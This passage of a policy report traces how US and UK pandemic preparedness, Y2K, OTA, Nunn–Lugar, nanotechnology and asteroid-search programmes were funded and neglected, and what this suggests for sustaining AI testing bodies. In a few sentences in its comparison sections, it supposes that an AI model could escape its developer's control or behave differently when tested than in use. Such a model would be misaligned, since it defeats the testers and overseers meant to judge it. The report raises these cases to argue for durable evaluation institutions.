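| 2002 (states), 2004 (hospitals) | After the anthrax letters | $940m | $1,680m | $515m | $880m |
| 2009 | H1N1 flu | $689m | $1,030m | – | – |
| 2015 | Ebola | $643m | $870m | $255m | $350m |
| 2020 | COVID-19 | $675m | $840m | $276m | $340m |
| 2025 | Five years after COVID-19 began | $735m | $735m | $305m | $305m |

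After inflation, the state grants have lost about 56% of their value since 2002 and the hospital grants about 65% since 2004. The hospital loss is probably a little larger, because the 2025 budget line also pays for some newer programmes.

These grants surged once, after the anthrax letters, and then lost value for two decades, even as H1N1, Ebola and COVID-19 broke out. Congress cut the hospital grants by more than $100 million in fiscal 2014, and doctors confirmed the first Ebola case diagnosed in the United States on the last day of that fiscal year.

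Emergency money came separately and in much larger amounts. The first COVID-19 spending law, in March 2020, set aside $950 million for state and local health departments, well above the regular grant for the whole year. But emergency money is temporary, and a health department cannot easily offer someone a long-term job on a grant that ends in two years. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* describes a short spike in resilience after each disaster, followed by a steady loss of many of the gains. Emergencies can also take money from the regular budget. In 2016, while Congress argued for months over Zika funding, the Obama administration took about $44 million from the state preparedness grants to pay for the response.

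COVID-19 had a somewhat more lasting effect. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that core funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, then rose to $9.2 billion in 2026. After adjusting for inflation, however, the agency had no more to spend in 2026 than in 2020, when its $7.9 billion budget was worth nearly $10 billion in 2025 dollars.

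### Why neglect is too simple a description

Preparedness spending never fell back to its level before the anthrax letters. The CDC started its bioterrorism grants to states in 1999 with about $40 million a year, or about $80 million in 2025 dollars. The state grants are now about nine times the latter figure, though campaigners call the current budget neglect.

The money also bought capabilities that still exist. According to *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*, the CDC reports that all or nearly all health departments can mobilise staff in an emergency and hand out medicines, which they could not do before 2001. The state and hospital grants are only a small part of federal health security spending. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that all federal health security programmes would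 cost about $12.9 billion in fiscal 2017, almost $800 million less than the year before. Only about a tenth of that was for pandemic flu and new infectious diseases. They had to make the estimate themselves because nobody in government kept a running total.

A stronger criticism is that officials prepared for the wrong things. Sharfstein and Lurie (2023), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*, argue that governments bought drugs and wrote plans on the assumption that ordinary health departments could put them to use. Some preparedness teams had a cupboard full of expensive new computers while colleagues in the same department faced yearly cuts. After the 2008 financial crisis, states and localities cut tens of thousands of public health jobs. So when COVID-19 arrived, the United States produced vaccines very quickly but had trouble with testing, contact tracing and collecting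 data. Lurie ran federal health preparedness under President Obama, so this is partly a criticism of programmes she once led.

Outside assessments missed these weaknesses. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a large international comparison, ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. The government still does not measure readiness well. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that state recipients must complete 34 activities over five years. It also found that the federal health department does not collect information on whether they have the 15 capabilities the programme is meant to build. A state can therefore complete every required activity without the department knowing whether the state's laboratories could handle a new virus.

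People who track only budgets can also miss losses of staff. President Trump proposed halving the CDC's budget for fiscal 2026, but Congress refused and kept funding roughly level, according to *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026). By then the administration had already cut thousands of health jobs. Between autumn 2024 and May 2026, the CDC lost about 3,600 people, or 28% of its staff, according to *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (Trust for America's Health, 2026).

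### BioShield, BARDA and the stockpile

Drug companies have little reason to develop a treatment for smallpox or anthrax, because the government is almost the only possible customer and might later decide not to buy it. Project BioShield was meant to solve this problem. In 2003 Congress set aside $5.6 billion to buy such products over the next ten years, and a 2004 law set the rules for spending it. Companies could invest for years knowing that the money already existed.

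The promise of a buyer was not enough at first, because the government paid mostly on delivery and small companies struggled to survive until then. Its largest early contract, worth $877.5 million, was with VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine. Officials cancelled it in December 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline to start a clinical trial. That month, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay companies in stages while they developed a product.

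Later Congresses moved or cancelled about $2.3 billion of the ten-year fund, roughly 40%, but most of that went to BARDA for related work. Setting the money aside in advance therefore kept it largely within biodefence but did not guarantee that it would be spent on its original purpose. The fund ran out in 2013, and BioShield has depended on yearly appropriations since. It received $255 million in fiscal 2014, less than half its earlier average. By fiscal 2026 its funding had risen to $850 million, close to that average after inflation.

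BioShield and BARDA are arguably the most successful of these programmes. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield had added 11 new products to the national stockpile by about 2014, but notes that the programme's success was still debated. Sharfstein and Lurie attribute the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines partly to earlier work on SARS and flu, and to purchasing powers Congress granted in 2006. That work helped years after most people had stopped thinking about the outbreaks that prompted it.

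These programmes recovered when the grants to states did not, plausibly because companies that make the products lobby for them, a new vaccine is easier to show a congressional committee than a filled vacancy, and members of both parties treat biodefence as national security. Nobody has tested these reasons against each other. The preference for products continues. In July 2026, federal health agencies asked for $53.3 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat, and wanted $33.2 billion of the total for BARDA, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

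The Strategic National Stockpile was harder to maintain because supplies get used and go out of date. It gave out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. When COVID-19 arrived, it had about 12 million usable ones. With a limited budget, officials had favoured drugs that no one else would stock, assuming that hospitals could buy masks on the open market. That assumption was reasonable for an ordinary year, but it failed disastrously in the pandemic because every country was trying to buy masks at once.

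The problem persisted after COVID-19. When mpox spread in 2022, the US stockpile had only about 2,400 ready doses of the newer smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox. Officials had let about 20 million doses expire while they waited for a version with a longer shelf life.

### An office without staff and a law without renewal

After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, the White House created a health security office in the National Security Council and drafted a pandemic playbook. In 2018 the Trump administration merged the office into another team. Officials said the merger simplified the structure and kept most of the experts, but it left no one at the White House whose main job was pandemics.

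Congress responded by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 to coordinate federal work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) explains. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and doctor. During the 2024 campaign, President Trump said he would disband it, arguing that it was expensive and that governments should move fast once they see an outbreak. In 2025 his administration left the office almost empty, which did not require Congress to repeal the law. Gerald Parker, the White House biosecurity adviser expected to oversee the office, resigned that July.

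The pandemic office suggests that a statute may not be enough to protect an AI testing body, because the law could stop a president from abolishing the office but could not make him staff it. The American AI centre would be somewhat harder to empty, since it has scientists inside a large agency and agreements with companies, while a White House coordinating office is little more than a director and a small staff.

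Congress has also neglected the wider preparedness law. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 created BARDA and gave the health department the lead in medical emergencies. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes that reflected a recent outbreak. The 2013 version, for example, added measures for children, whom H1N1 had hit hard. Many of the law's provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress has not renewed them.

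Members of Congress disagreed over whether the bill should also deal with drug shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), but opposition to preparedness was not the main obstacle. A large spending bill included a renewal in December 2024, but Congress left it out of the smaller version it passed. On 24 November 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced another renewal, as announced in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). This Congress is about to end, so they will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next one.

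So far, the lapse has done less damage than one might expect. Most of the expired provisions only authorised spending, and Congress has kept funding the main programmes without them. Trahan's office says the gap creates uncertainty for agencies and suppliers. A bigger harm may be that Congress has missed its usual chance to revise the whole law after an outbreak, although the 2022 act made some of the changes that COVID-19 had shown were necessary.

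### Exercise Cygnus and the British Inquiry

Britain's inadequate preparation for COVID-19 is harder to blame on a lack of official concern. Pandemic flu had been at or near the top of the government's risk register since 2008. In October 2016, more than 950 people from central and local government, the health service and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic.

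The report set out 22 detailed lessons. Officials were to write a single overview of how all parts of government would respond, study how the public would react, and prepare emergency legislation. They were also to work out how social care and the health service could cope with far more patients than usual. By the time COVID-19 arrived, the government had fully carried out only eight of the 22 lessons.

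Legal preparation got further than most other preparation. Officials had already drafted a pandemic flu bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Care homes were much less ready. A few lawyers can draft a bill, but adding capacity in social care takes a lot of money and the cooperation of local councils and thousands of private care homes.

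The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, gave several reasons for the country's poor preparation. From 2018 the government moved staff from pandemic work to planning for a no-deal Brexit. Responsibility was spread across too many committees and agencies. The national strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that the next pandemic would be flu and that it would spread whatever anyone did. Officials therefore planned to cope with many deaths and thought too little about how to prevent them. Ministers rarely heard from experts who disagreed with this approach, and did not question it enough.

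Neglect can explain why staff were diverted, but not why officials assumed the pandemic would be flu. Even if they had acted on all 22 lessons, they would still have been following a plan for a different disease. Alice, a smaller exercise in 2016, dealt with a coronavirus and raised the issues of quarantine and contact tracing, but it had little effect on the national plan. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI by rehearsing for cyberattacks, which their agencies already understand, but not for a model that escapes its developer's control.

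Hallett recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, after which the government would publish what it planned to change. She also recommended an independent statutory body to examine the country's readiness. The government held a large national exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. Cygnus was also a good exercise, but officials had not acted on many of its lessons when Covid arrived, so the value of Pegasus depends on how many of its own lessons they have carried out by, say, 2029.

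### International promises

The World Bank set up a working group on this problem in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic. Its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, found that most countries needed to spend only about $0.50 to $1.50 per person each year on preparedness. The obstacle was mainly political, because finance ministers saw no return in years without an outbreak, and much of the benefit of stopping a disease early goes to other countries. The group wanted every government to have outsiders assess its readiness, work out the cost of filling the gaps, and pay for as much as possible from its own taxes. It also suggested that the International Monetary Fund include pandemic risk in its economic reviews, to give countries a financial reason to prepare.

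COVID-19 came less than three years later and led to the creation of the Pandemic Fund. The fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 to help poorer countries build laboratories, monitor disease and train staff. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad. By 2025, donors had pledged roughly $3 billion in total, enough to cover less than four months of the estimated need. In the first round, countries asked for about $2.5 billion and the fund gave out $338 million. The estimate may be too high, since the organisations that made it also stood to manage some of the money, but the pledges would be too small even if the true need were half as large.

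The World Health Assembly also adopted a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation and without the United States, which was leaving the World Health Organization. Countries put off the hardest question, which was what they should get in return for sharing samples of a dangerous virus. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the World Health Organization 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it free. An annex setting out how this would work was due in May 2026 but is still unfinished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. The shared thresholds for severe AI risk that ministers promised in Seoul stalled in much the same way, because it was easier to agree that thresholds were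 needed than to decide what they should be.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Preparing for pandemics has two big political advantages over preparing for AI, and one is that outbreaks recur. Between 2001 and 2020 the United States had the anthrax letters, SARS, a bird flu scare, H1N1, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, so officials rarely went more than about five years without a reminder. There is no comparable record of severe harm from AI.

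Pandemic preparedness also has the advantage of a professional constituency. Every state has epidemiologists, and the federal grants pay some of their salaries. When the White House tried to end the hospital grants in 2025, both Republican and Democratic states defended them, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025). Texas had received more than $20 million that year. By contrast, almost nobody outside Washington would lose a job if Congress closed the American AI testing centre.

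Public health experts also agree about most of the basics, such as the need for a health department to have a laboratory, though they may argue over masks or school closures. AI specialists disagree about how likely a loss of control is, which tests would detect the danger, and whether a government could respond in time. A legislator who wants to cut an AI programme can therefore easily find a respected scientist who thinks it is pointless.

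If regular preparedness grants lost more than half their value despite all these advantages, the outlook for AI seems poor. The record does not support expecting frequent incidents to keep AI budgets growing. Congress was often reminded of the threat of disease, but it mostly responded with emergency money, which may have made it easier to let the regular grants shrink.

There are also reasons to expect AI preparedness to do better. Testing, at least, would be much cheaper, since the American centre's budget of about $10 million is around 1.4% of the cost of the state health grants. A testing team can also be useful in a year without a disaster, because developers keep releasing models for it to examine, whereas a smallpox vaccine is useful only if the disease returns. But a test written for today's models may be obsolete in two years, while the vaccine still works on the same virus after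 twenty. The most durable American successes in pandemic preparedness were products that officials could buy once and keep for years. Much of what AI preparedness needs is skilled people, whom governments have found the hardest part of pandemic preparedness to keep.

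## Six earlier programmes for technological and natural hazards

Pandemic planners could expect a new outbreak every few years to remind politicians why their work mattered. Most programmes against unusual hazards get fewer reminders, so they depend more on how governments set them up and fund them. The six American programmes in the table began between 1972 and 2001 and had very different outcomes. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

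| Programme | What raised attention | What the government created | Money | After interest fell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA oversight, 1974 | Scientists' own warning | A committee and guidelines at the National Institutes of Health; no statute of its own | No large separate budget | Officials relaxed the rules as evidence came in | No known outbreak from the experiments that caused the alarm |
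| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 | Congress relied on the executive branch for technical advice | An agency of Congress, under a statute still in force | $21.3m at its peak in 1995; nothing after 1996 | Congress stopped the money | About 750 reports and papers; no numerical target |
| Nunn–Lugar programme, 1991 | The collapse of the Soviet Union | A Defense Department programme, under a statute | Up to $400m in 1992; about $350m in 2024 | It moved to new countries and weapons | Over 7,500 warheads deactivated; three states free of nuclear weapons |
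| Year 2000 repair, about 1996 | A fixed date on which computers might fail | A temporary White House council, under an executive order | $8.5bn over four years | The council closed in 2000, as planned | Deadline met, with few serious failures |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative, 2001 | Hopes for new industries, and some fear of new materials | A programme across many agencies, under a 2003 statute | $2.2bn in 2024, of which $54m for responsible development | Money continued without a renewed law | A large research base; no numerical safety target |
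| Asteroid search, 1998 | Scientists' surveys and a request from a House committee | A NASA office, with a target in a 2005 statute | $4m a year until 2009; $40m in 2014; $41m in 2025, plus a $1.6bn telescope | Money stayed far below what the target required | 45% of the target asteroids found by April 2025; the law set 90% by 2020 |

### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

People remember these six programmes because they are instructive, so the six cannot show how often such programmes succeed. Suppose, for example, that governments start 100 hazard programmes, of which 20 last and 80 soon close, and that historians write about ten that lasted and five that closed. A reader of all 15 histories would find that two-thirds of the programmes in them lasted, although only one-fifth of all 100 did.

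The bias can also run the other way, because people write more about the abolition of a respected office than about forty years of competent routine work. Calculating a survival rate requires a list of every agency, including forgotten ones. All six cases are also American, and everyone who cites them already knows how they turned out.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. For example, one agency's failure to meet a clear legal target shows that such targets do not guarantee results.

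### Gene splicing and rules that loosened with the evidence

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee that October. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to work out safety rules, and NIH issued guidelines in June 1976.

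Public alarm grew after the guidelines came out. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, none of which became law. NIH could enforce the guidelines without a law because it funded much of the research, and a university that broke them risked losing its grants. Each university also had to run its own biosafety committee, which kept the federal cost low. But if a company took no federal money, NIH could only ask it to comply.

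NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s, and it had evidence for doing so. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Critics replied that scientists had too much influence over rules for their own work, and that tests on one virus could not rule out every danger. Even so, the retreat followed new information about the risk, unlike the American retreat on AI in early 2025.

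The committee later reviewed gene therapy trials, until NIH ended that role in 2019 and gave it a broader brief on new biotechnologies. NIH was still amending the guidelines in 2024. Nobody can say how much harm the guidelines prevented, because if most of the experiments were safe anyway, there would have been no outbreak even without the guidelines.

### The year 2000 deadline

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The flaw threatened payments, power supplies and air traffic control, and officials could not postpone the deadline for fixing it.

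Even so, most organisations started late. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's Y2K council from February 1998, said Y2K had been "just another problem battling for scarce resources" in many organisations, according to Route Fifty's *The lesson of Y2K* (2000). Costs rose as agencies discovered how much they had to repair. The estimated federal cost rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. Congress provided more than $3 billion of emergency money in late 1998. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, publicly graded each agency's progress.

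Engineers could also check their work before the deadline by setting a system's clock forward. Agencies could therefore show that they had finished, which let Horn identify those that had not. In January 2000, GAO's *Leadership and Partnerships Result in Limited Rollover Disruptions* found that most failures were minor and that few had affected the public. That September, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* credited sustained oversight by both parties in Congress and regular reporting by agencies.

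The council closed once its work was done. Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000) reported that GAO hoped to keep some of the momentum and urged Congress to consider creating a chief information officer for the whole government. Y2K left one modest permanent change, a similar post that a 2002 law created in the White House budget office. Its holder took the title of federal chief information officer in 2009.

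### Was the Y2K money wasted?

American government and industry together spent $100 billion on the Y2K problem, according to Government Executive. When almost nothing went wrong, many people concluded that experts had exaggerated it. But the New Year would have been quiet whether the preventive work had succeeded or been unnecessary, so the lack of failures couldn't show whether those people were right.

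The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare came through about as well as those that had spent heavily, which is better evidence for the sceptics than the lack of disasters. If the danger had been as great as people had warned, the unprepared should have suffered more. On this view, most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

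Defenders answer that the less prepared countries generally relied less on computers, and that many of them used software that American companies had already repaired. Late starters could also copy methods that others had paid to develop. These arguments are more convincing for countries than for small firms in the United States, which used the same software as everyone else and often did little to prepare.

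The flaw was real, and some repairs missed it. American intelligence lost information from some spy satellites for several hours at New Year. In Sheffield, a computer miscalculated ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Waiting for a failure does little harm when the result is a wrong date on a shop's invoices, but it would have been reckless for a hospital or a power grid.

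Some of the money was probably still wasted. Jerry Slaymaker, an adviser at the Environmental Protection Agency, told Route Fifty that code repairs took longer, cost more and carried more risk than necessary. His criticism of how agencies did the work is compatible with the work being necessary. The $100 billion also includes new computers that organisations would soon have bought anyway. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) reports that only seven of 24 major agencies told auditors they separately tracked their actual spending. Nobody can now separate these amounts for the federal government as a result.

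The most reasonable conclusion is that repairing critical systems was worth it but much of the other work was not. A programme can make such disputes easier to settle by recording, before anything goes wrong, each fault it finds and what that fault would have done. Britain's count of more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems is a start, but it does not show how many an attacker could have used.

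### An asteroid target that NASA could count, and missed

More than four years after its deadline, NASA was only about halfway to its target for finding asteroids. The search had a numerical target, a deadline and a named agency, and auditors reported publicly on its progress. The evidence from the AI pledges suggests that a promise with these features should have done well.

Interest grew in the early 1990s. In 1994, around when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, a House committee asked NASA to catalogue within ten years all the asteroids and comets over 1 kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA set up a programme office in 1998. By July 2014 NASA had found about 95% of near-Earth objects of that size, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). This was a considerable success, although it took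 longer than the ten years the committee had requested.

In 2005 Congress gave NASA a harder target, to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide, which could each devastate a region, by 2020. But the programme's budget stayed at $4 million a year until fiscal 2009, almost four years into the fifteen NASA had been given. Funding reached $40 million in 2014, the year after an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. The explosion can explain only part of this growth, because the increases had begun two years before it.

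By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of the target objects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Progress towards even a countable target like this has to be estimated, because nobody knows exactly how many asteroids remain unseen. The 2014 audit put the share found at about 10%, while the 2025 audit gave 24% for the same year.

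Bruce Betts, chief scientist of The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, blames the missed deadline on a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). Funding problems contributed to this lack. NASA has long planned a space telescope called NEO Surveyor, which can detect the heat of dark asteroids, but has repeatedly delayed it. *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (Dreier, 2020) reported one postponement, made for budget reasons that NASA had not explained. The project needed $174.2 million for fiscal 2023 but got $90 million. The resulting change of plan moved the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

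The asteroid search also competed with more prestigious science. NASA managers usually choose missions for what they might discover, which favours a Mars rover over a catalogue of hazards. As of May 2025, the planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant, helped by part-time staff and a contractor. Another NASA office drafted a report on these problems in 2023 but never released it because it expected resistance from senior managers. The search had these problems even though six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

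The target was still useful because auditors could measure NASA's failure to meet it. In 2020 the NASA Office of Inspector General warned that without a space telescope NASA would probably not finish until 2040. NASA then committed money to NEO Surveyor, and a 2022 law required a progress report every year until the agency reaches 90%. For fiscal 2026 Congress provided $300 million for the telescope, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. NASA (2026) reported in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. If the telescope launches by June 2028 and needs the planned ten to twelve years, it will finish between 2038 and 2040, so delays have used up most of the time it was supposed to save.

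Other parts of the programme have worked. In September 2022 a NASA spacecraft hit an asteroid and changed its orbit. In January 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1%, and NASA alerted other agencies and the United Nations under a procedure it had written in advance. More observations soon reduced the estimate to a negligible level. NASA and the federal emergency agency have also held five exercises since 2013.

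In 2025 auditors expected funding to fall sharply after fiscal 2027, when the telescope would be nearly built. The drop would come just before April 2029, when the asteroid Apophis will pass close enough to see with the naked eye, which will probably be the best publicity the programme ever gets.

### A respected office with few defenders

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that lawmakers could judge the president's projects without relying on his experts. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised the office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, though it peaked in 1992 when adjusted for inflation.

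Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and Congress itself was an easy place to start cutting. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said other agencies could do the same work. The House voted to move a smaller version of OTA into the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the Service, and the final law closed OTA. This saved about $22 million a year, or roughly 1.5 cents of every $1,000 the federal government spent. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving "largely symbolic".

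Some of the criticism was fair. OTA's reports could take 18 months or more, so legislators sometimes voted before the relevant one arrived. Conservatives also accused the office of bias, especially after it doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. Defenders said its analysis was correct, but even a correct report could lose it support. OTA had fewer ways to gain support, because it set out options without recommending one and no industry or state depended on it for money.

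Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so it could revive the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to begin doing so. The final budget gave OTA nothing but added $40 million for GAO, partly to hire science staff, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. At a hearing that December, a Republican cited a 1984 accusation that OTA had leaked secrets about the missile shield.

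Some of OTA's function has therefore survived in GAO, a larger agency that Congress needs for other reasons. GAO opened a science and technology office in 2019 with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. But GAO had produced only 16 technology assessments since 2002, and for several years before that Congress had no dedicated body to produce them.

### Nanotechnology money and the share for safety

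Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where materials can behave in unusual ways. The federal initiative began in 2001, mainly to develop new products. Some researchers worried that particles small enough to enter cells might harm workers or consumers, and the initiative has funded research on these risks.

The initiative's governing law dates from 2003, and its spending authorisations ended in fiscal 2008. That year the House passed a renewal by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate did not act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013). Later bills failed too. Almost unanimous support in one chamber was not enough to secure a renewal, which is a bad sign for the AI testing bill that passed its House committee by 29 votes to none.

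The lapse hardly affected funding. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) gives totals of $2.25 billion for fiscal 2024 and nearly $47 billion since 2001, including the 2026 request. The initiative's budget is the sum of what agencies choose to spend on nanotechnology, each for its own reasons, so Congress has no single fund to cut. Officials have also adapted their justification to current priorities, and now present the research as a foundation for AI, quantum computing and defence.

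Research on risks has less protection. "Responsible development", the category that includes health and environmental safety, received $53.9 million in 2024, or 2.4% of the total. For 2026 the White House proposed $15.5 million, a cut of 71%, compared with 36% for the initiative as a whole. It also proposed cutting funding for the federal institute for workplace safety from $10.5 million to zero. These were requests, and Congress rejected several similar cuts that year, but they show that officials considered this research expendable.

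Governments can also overstate their spending on safety research. GAO's *Accuracy of Data on Federally Funded Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2008) followed an audit of projects that agencies had reported as safety research in 2006. About 18% of the money had gone to projects that were not mainly about risks. A government could similarly mislead people about its spending on "AI safety", perhaps unintentionally, by counting research that mostly makes products more reliable.

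### Soviet weapons and the defence budget

The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it fell apart in 1991. An early proposal in Congress to send it $1 billion in aid collapsed, partly because voters disliked foreign aid during a recession. In November, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, wrote a narrower law that paid for securing and dismantling the weapons, according to *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, an account by Lugar's office. The money came from the Defense Department, so supporters could describe it as defence spending. Many supporters saw the programme as an emergency response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003).

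The programme outlasted the emergency by many years. Kazakhstan gave up its last nuclear weapons in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus did so in 1996. American money was not the only reason, since the three countries also received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* credits the programme with deactivating more than 7,500 warheads, though deactivating a warhead does not necessarily destroy it.

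Support for threat reduction was never automatic. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012) lists disputes over access to Russian sites, coordination between American agencies, and the president's power to waive conditions set by Congress. In 2002 new projects were delayed for months because the Bush administration would not certify, as Congress required, that Russia was keeping its arms control commitments.

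The programme lasted partly because it took on new work. In 2004 it began helping Albania destroy its chemical weapons, its first project outside the former Soviet Union, and it later expanded its work on dangerous germs. It now works with more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Its budget was about $500 million a year in the early 2010s and about $350 million in 2024. After inflation, the 2024 budget is roughly 60% less than the $400 million Congress allowed for 1992, although the Pentagon was slow to spend that money. A smaller budget may be reasonable, since the programme has finished its largest task.

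The programme probably benefited from being part of the yearly defence bill, because it did not need to win a separate vote. Two respected senators from different parties also defended it, and one of them, Lugar, stayed in office until 2013. Because the programme had both advantages at once, it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

### How closely AI resembles each case

Concern about **recombinant DNA** began much as concern about AI did, with early warnings from some of the people doing the research. NIH could withhold grants, but frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. They resemble the biotechnology companies that NIH could only ask to comply, so AI oversight needs a law more than oversight of recombinant DNA research did.

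**Nunn–Lugar** offers less guidance because inspectors could count missiles and watch workers cut them up, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. The relevant similarity is political, since both Nunn–Lugar and the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI come from defence acts. The committee has no public record, which suggests that being written into a defence act is not enough without sponsors who check on the results.

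**The year 2000 repair** resembles one part of AI preparedness, finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. But new AI models keep finding new flaws, so this work has no end date. For loss of control over AI, nobody has a test as conclusive as setting a computer's clock forward to check for the year 2000 flaw. A model can behave well in every test and still behave differently in actual use.

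**The asteroid search** offers the most useful lesson about targets. Severe AI harm, like a large asteroid impact, has so far been too rare to keep voters' attention. Unlike an asteroid, a dangerous model might behave differently when tested and so appear less capable than it is. But few companies make frontier models, so a government could still count the share of new ones that its own staff test before release. NASA's record suggests that legislators should fund the testing when they set the target, and that the target may be worth having even if the agency misses it.

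**Nanotechnology**, like AI, draws both promotion and caution from governments. The US centre belongs to a department that exists to promote business, and its third name puts "Advancing Innovation" before standards. A separate budget line for testing severe risks would at least make cuts to that testing visible.

**OTA** is probably the closest match for the centre. Like the centre, it employed respected experts whose findings other people could ignore, and it had too little money for its closure to matter to many voters. The centre's budget of $10 million is less than half of OTA's last full budget, even before adjusting for inflation. Unlike OTA, the centre has support from OpenAI and other developers, which want a competent federal tester. That support could disappear if the centre published findings that delayed an expensive model, much as OTA's report on the missile shield turned conservatives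 against OTA.

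## Institutional designs that keep money and work going

A testing body that could lose its supporters the first time it delays an expensive model needs protection that doesn't depend on popularity. Governments have tried many kinds, including fixed terms for directors and budgets set years ahead. Single cases such as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) aren't enough to judge how well any of these protections usually works, but researchers have followed hundreds of American agencies and tested a few of them.

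### What happened to hundreds of American agencies

Peters and Hogwood found that organisational activity peaks during or just after the height of public concern, and they also studied what happened to organisations afterwards. For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, they coded 2,071 changes in the structure of the federal government between March 1933 and mid-1982. Their tables list 786 new organisations and 973 replacements of one organisation by another with similar work. The remaining 312 changes were abolitions with no replacement. The government therefore replaced organisations about three times as often as it abolished them outright.

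Replacement was especially common just after a surge. In commerce policy, which was busiest during the New Deal, replacements made up 38% of changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood suggest that governments that do a lot quickly make mistakes they later have to fix. They also found that activity usually stayed higher after a peak than before it, as Downs had predicted, though the whole federal government was growing in those decades. They counted changes, not how long agencies lasted, so their figures can't be used to estimate the odds that an agency founded at a peak will last ten years.

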